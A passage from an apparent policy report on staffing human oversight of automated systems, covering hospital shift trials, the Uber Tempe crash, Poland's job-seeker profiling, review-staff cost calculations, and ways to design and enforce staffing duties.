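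Of the six hospital units, the three that had the most patients per trainee under the old schedule all got worse when shifts became shorter, while the unit with the fewest had about three-quarters fewer errors. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* reports that one unit had four or five patients per trainee before the change and another had 10. Six hospitals are a small sample, and the busy ones may have differed in other ways, such as how closely senior doctors supervised. Handovers are a less likely explanation, because they became more frequent at all six units and only three got worse.

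An earlier trial by some of the same researchers, published in 2004, avoided the problem by adding a doctor. The unit had three trainees on the long schedule and four on the short one, so the workload per trainee was about the same on both. Trainees made 36 percent more serious errors on the long schedule. The trial covered only one hospital, but together the two results suggest that shorter shifts help when the hospital adds a doctor to cover the work.

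The unadjusted result is the relevant one for a legislature that plans to limit hours without regulating staffing, because it includes how employers respond when they are not required to hire. American regulators took this approach in 2011, when they introduced the 16-hour limit for trainee doctors without firm workload limits or money for more staff. This may be one reason why FIRST and iCOMPARE found no benefit to patients, although FIRST did not collect workload data that could confirm it.

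To keep the workload at 6.7 patients each, the ROSTERS units would have needed

8.8 / 6.7 = 1.31

times as many trainees on duty under the new schedule. An AI overseer's workload can be just as sensitive. In the earlier example of the clinician with thirty beds, each bed produced an alert every two hours and the average alert waited nine minutes. If the hospital shortened the shift but added six beds, the clinician would be busy 90 percent of the time instead of 75, and the average wait would be

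(0.9 × 3) / 0.1 = 27 minutes

A better-rested clinician would probably handle each alert more accurately, but would get to it 18 minutes later.

### The second operator in Tempe

Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, had one operator when it killed a pedestrian on 18 March 2018. Until the previous autumn, the company had put two people in each car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, and the other sat beside them and recorded unusual events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made the recording simpler, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people.

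The US safety board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), ruled out fatigue. The operator had had time for seven hours' sleep before her shift, which started at 7:30 p.m., and had been driving for about 45 minutes when the car hit the pedestrian at 9:58 p.m. Uber already limited driving to 10 hours and required a break after four and a half hours. None of the limits discussed so far on hours, rest or watching without a break would have stopped her from driving that evening.

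The driver was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision as a contributing factor. Uber had removed the second operator, which gave the driver a tablet to look at and took away someone who might have noticed the danger and whose presence reminded her to do her job.

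We cannot know whether a colleague with a laptop would have seen the pedestrian in time, but the driver probably would not have watched television for 40 minutes with a colleague beside them. Better technology might have helped more than a second person. Uber switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. In simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements.

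Uber's Tempe centre employed 254 operators for 40 cars, so a legal check of total staff alone would not have revealed a shortage. The company told investigators that using one operator per car let it run more cars. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift with a break after two, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Because it made these changes together, we can't tell from its later record how much the second person contributed.

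The new camera addressed a weakness that extra staff would not have fixed. The old cars also had driver-facing cameras, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, usually after someone had reported a problem, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year.

### Overloaded advisers in Poland

Poland's employment offices were already short of staff in 2014, when the government introduced the profiling software described earlier. The software placed 2 percent of unemployed people in the first of its three categories, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. People in the third category had restricted access to programmes that might help them find work, so someone wrongly placed there could miss out on a training course or a subsidised job.

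Advisers were supposed to catch these mistakes, but the EDPS briefing noted that they were overloaded and that some managers discouraged overrides. Checking a category properly took time. The software calculated its score from standard answers to an interview, so an adviser who suspected an error had to work out which answer had caused it. The question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers on its own.

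The job seekers could do little of this checking themselves. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that the ministry recommended that advisers hide the questionnaire and its standard answers from job seekers, who might try to manipulate the result. An overworked adviser was therefore the main person who could notice that the software had misjudged someone.

More advisers would have solved only part of the problem. HIIG notes that the rules themselves made it difficult to change a person's category. An adviser with fewer clients might have found more errors and still been unable to correct them. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish caseworkers, finds that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all influenced their oversight. Staffing belongs to only one of these four categories.

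### What enough staff would cost

One post that somebody must fill all year takes 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours. If a full-time employee works 1,700 hours a year after holidays, illness and training, the employer needs

8,760 / 1,700 = 5.2 people

The gas company in the earlier example planned to use four people at 42 hours a week, which works only if none of them takes a day off. At the same €60,000 each, 5.2 people would cost about €310,000 a year.

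Regular breaks from the screen add to this. If each person watches for 20 minutes and then spends 10 minutes away from the screen, the employer needs one and a half people on duty for each screen, or

(8,760 × 1.5) / 1,700 = 7.7 people

The extra two and a half people would cost about €155,000 a year. The calculation is based on three people sharing two screens, as they could in a large control room. A company with a single screen would need two people on duty, or 10.3 on the payroll, unless someone already in the building could take over. A trained warehouse supervisor, for example, could relieve the operator for 10 minutes in every 30 and do other work in between. A break rule that allowed this would be much cheaper for small deployers.

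A maximum shift length may not require any more staff. Two 12-hour shifts and three eight-hour shifts both fill a day, so the post still takes 5.2 people, although handovers rise from 730 a year to 1,095. A limit on weekly hours requires more people to cover the post if staff have been working beyond it. If three people had covered the post at 56 hours a week each, a 48-hour limit would mean the company had to hire a fourth or leave the screen unwatched for 24 hours a week. To prevent the company from leaving it unwatched, the law would also have to require someone to be at the screen.

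Case review costs more, because the work grows with the number of decisions. Suppose a bank's software makes 2,000 lending decisions a day and a proper review of each takes six minutes. That comes to

2,000 × 6 / 60 = 200 hours

of review a day. If each reviewer spends six hours of an eight-hour day on cases and the rest on breaks, training and discussion, the bank needs about 33 reviewers at work. If the decisions arrive every day of the year, it needs about 57 on the payroll, since each works only about 212 days. At €60,000 each, they would cost €3.4 million a year, or roughly €4.70 a case.

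If the bank allowed one minute for each case instead of six, it would save about €2.9 million a year. Hours limits would not prevent this, because nobody would have to work late. Rest also accounts for only a small part of the staff needed. Reducing each reviewer's daily time on cases from six hours to five would require about seven more people on duty, while allowing six minutes per case instead of one requires nearly 28 more.

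The bank could also send fewer cases to people. Seven reviewers could handle the work if they checked only the 400 decisions the software was least certain about. The EDPS accepts that organisations with very large caseloads may have to review a sample, but warns that errors in the other cases can go unnoticed and that sampling often finds harm only after it has happened. It recommends checking a larger share where the risk is high or the system is less confident. Selecting cases by confidence would suit a bank whose software is usually right when it reports high confidence, but would be dangerous if the software also reported high confidence in its worst mistakes.

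### Forms a staffing duty can take

Lawmakers could require a fixed number of people, a staffing ratio, a cap on workload, a minimum time for each review or "sufficient" staff. An employer that wants to save money can get around any of these requirements.

| Duty | Where it fits best | How an employer could evade it | Records that would reveal this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed headcount | A screen or control room that needs constant watching | Give the second person other work, or count someone who is on a break | Each person's logins and tasks, with times |
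| Ratio of systems or patients to overseers | Vehicle fleets and hospital wards | Average the ratio over the day, or count managers and trainees | The ratio for each hour, with names and qualifications |
| Workload cap | Alerts and queues of cases | Raise the alarm threshold, bundle decisions into one "case" or let the excess through unchecked | Changes to alarm settings, the backlog and decisions nobody reviewed |
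| Minimum review time | Decisions about individual people | Leave cases open on the screen, or open several at once | Overlapping reviews and results on planted errors |
| "Sufficient" staff | Work that varies too much for one number | Write an assessment that justifies the existing roster | The assessment's date, its assumptions and the actual workload |

A fixed headcount is the easiest duty to inspect, but the rule also has to specify what those people must do. Uber's second operator spent much of the trip on a laptop, and a rule requiring two people in the car would not have required both to watch the road. Adopting the EDPS checklist's point that operators should have no other tasks during oversight would close this gap. A fixed headcount also does not adjust to the volume of alerts, and two people who can easily handle ten an hour may be unable to handle a hundred.

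Staffing ratios, such as those for drones and driverless taxis, adjust to volume, but an average ratio can be met even when staffing is dangerously low at night. Suppose a ward with 60 monitored patients has 12 clinicians on a 12-hour day shift and four on a 12-hour night shift. The average is eight clinicians, or 7.5 patients each, but each night clinician has 15. A law could prevent this by applying the ratio to every hour.

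A workload cap protects overseers directly by limiting how much each one has to do. At six minutes a case, a reviewer capped at 60 cases a shift has enough time to finish them within a six-hour limit. But a cap alone does not make the employer hire anyone. The bank could keep 20 reviewers, let them handle 1,200 cases a day and leave 800 customers waiting. A deadline for each decision would solve this problem, provided the system could not approve or reject cases by itself when the deadline passed.

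Minimum review times work best when the decisions are similar. A six-minute minimum wastes time on an obvious case and may be far too short for a complicated one. Lawmakers could instead require a minimum average over each reviewer's day, which would allow two minutes on an easy application and 20 on a hard one. The employer might then add trivial cases to the queue to reduce the time it had to give the hard ones, unless the rule set separate averages for different kinds of decision.

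A general standard avoids these problems but is harder to enforce. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires "sufficient human resources", but an employer can describe almost any staffing level as sufficient until someone calculates how many people the work requires. Data protection law has a similar gap. According to *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), European guidance requires oversight of automated decisions to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture", but there is still no full definition of what makes human intervention meaningful.

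Lawmakers could require each deployer to write down the expected number of cases or alerts, the time each takes and the hours each overseer has for them, and then to staff the work accordingly. An inspector could compare those assumptions with the system's logs. If a bank had planned for six-minute reviews and the logs showed an average of 70 seconds, it would have to explain the difference. The same rule would work for hospitals, banks and warehouses, without a national staffing ratio for each. It is also harder to evade than a single number, because a false assumption about volume or time would conflict with the logs. Employers could still choose an unreasonably short review time at the start, so a regulator would need the power to reject it.

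### Outsourced reviewers

A deployer can also hand the review to a contractor and leave staffing to them, as large social media companies already do with content moderation. If the legal duty covers only the deployer's own employees, the deployer can avoid it by outsourcing. The duty should therefore stay with the deployer, wherever the reviewers work and whoever pays them.

The price in the contract can show whether the promised reviews are possible. In the bank example, an hour of actual review costs about €47. A contractor with the same costs that charged €1 a case could pay for

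60 / 47 = 1.3 minutes

of work on each. A contractor whose costs were €10 an hour could pay for six minutes, so a low price is a reason to examine the logs and does not prove that the reviews are rushed.

Contractors can also promise the same people to several clients. If three banks each pay for 10 full-time reviewers and the contractor has only 15, each bank's paperwork may still look complete. An inspector could discover this by comparing the times each reviewer worked for each client. The contractor would have to give each reviewer a single identification code across all its contracts, which need not reveal names to the banks. The same records would show whether anyone had worked back-to-back shifts for different clients. If the contractor is outside the EU, the inspector may have no power to demand the records, so the deployer's contract would have to guarantee access.

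### What override records can show

The EDPS checklist recommends recording every override and how often operators disagree with the system and with each other. A low override rate is a reason to look more closely, but it can have more than one cause. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, the Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. The officers may have deferred to the software too readily, or the software may usually have been right.

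Override rates are more informative when compared with workload. Suppose reviewers change 8 percent of decisions on days when they have 40 cases and 2 percent on days when they have 120. Unless the cases on busy days are much easier, the reviewers are probably missing errors when they are rushed. The deployer can check by planting the same kinds of error on quiet and busy days. If reviewers catch 85 percent on quiet days and 50 percent on busy ones, the deployer needs more reviewers or fewer cases. If they catch 50 percent on both, hiring more people to do the same job is unlikely to help much.
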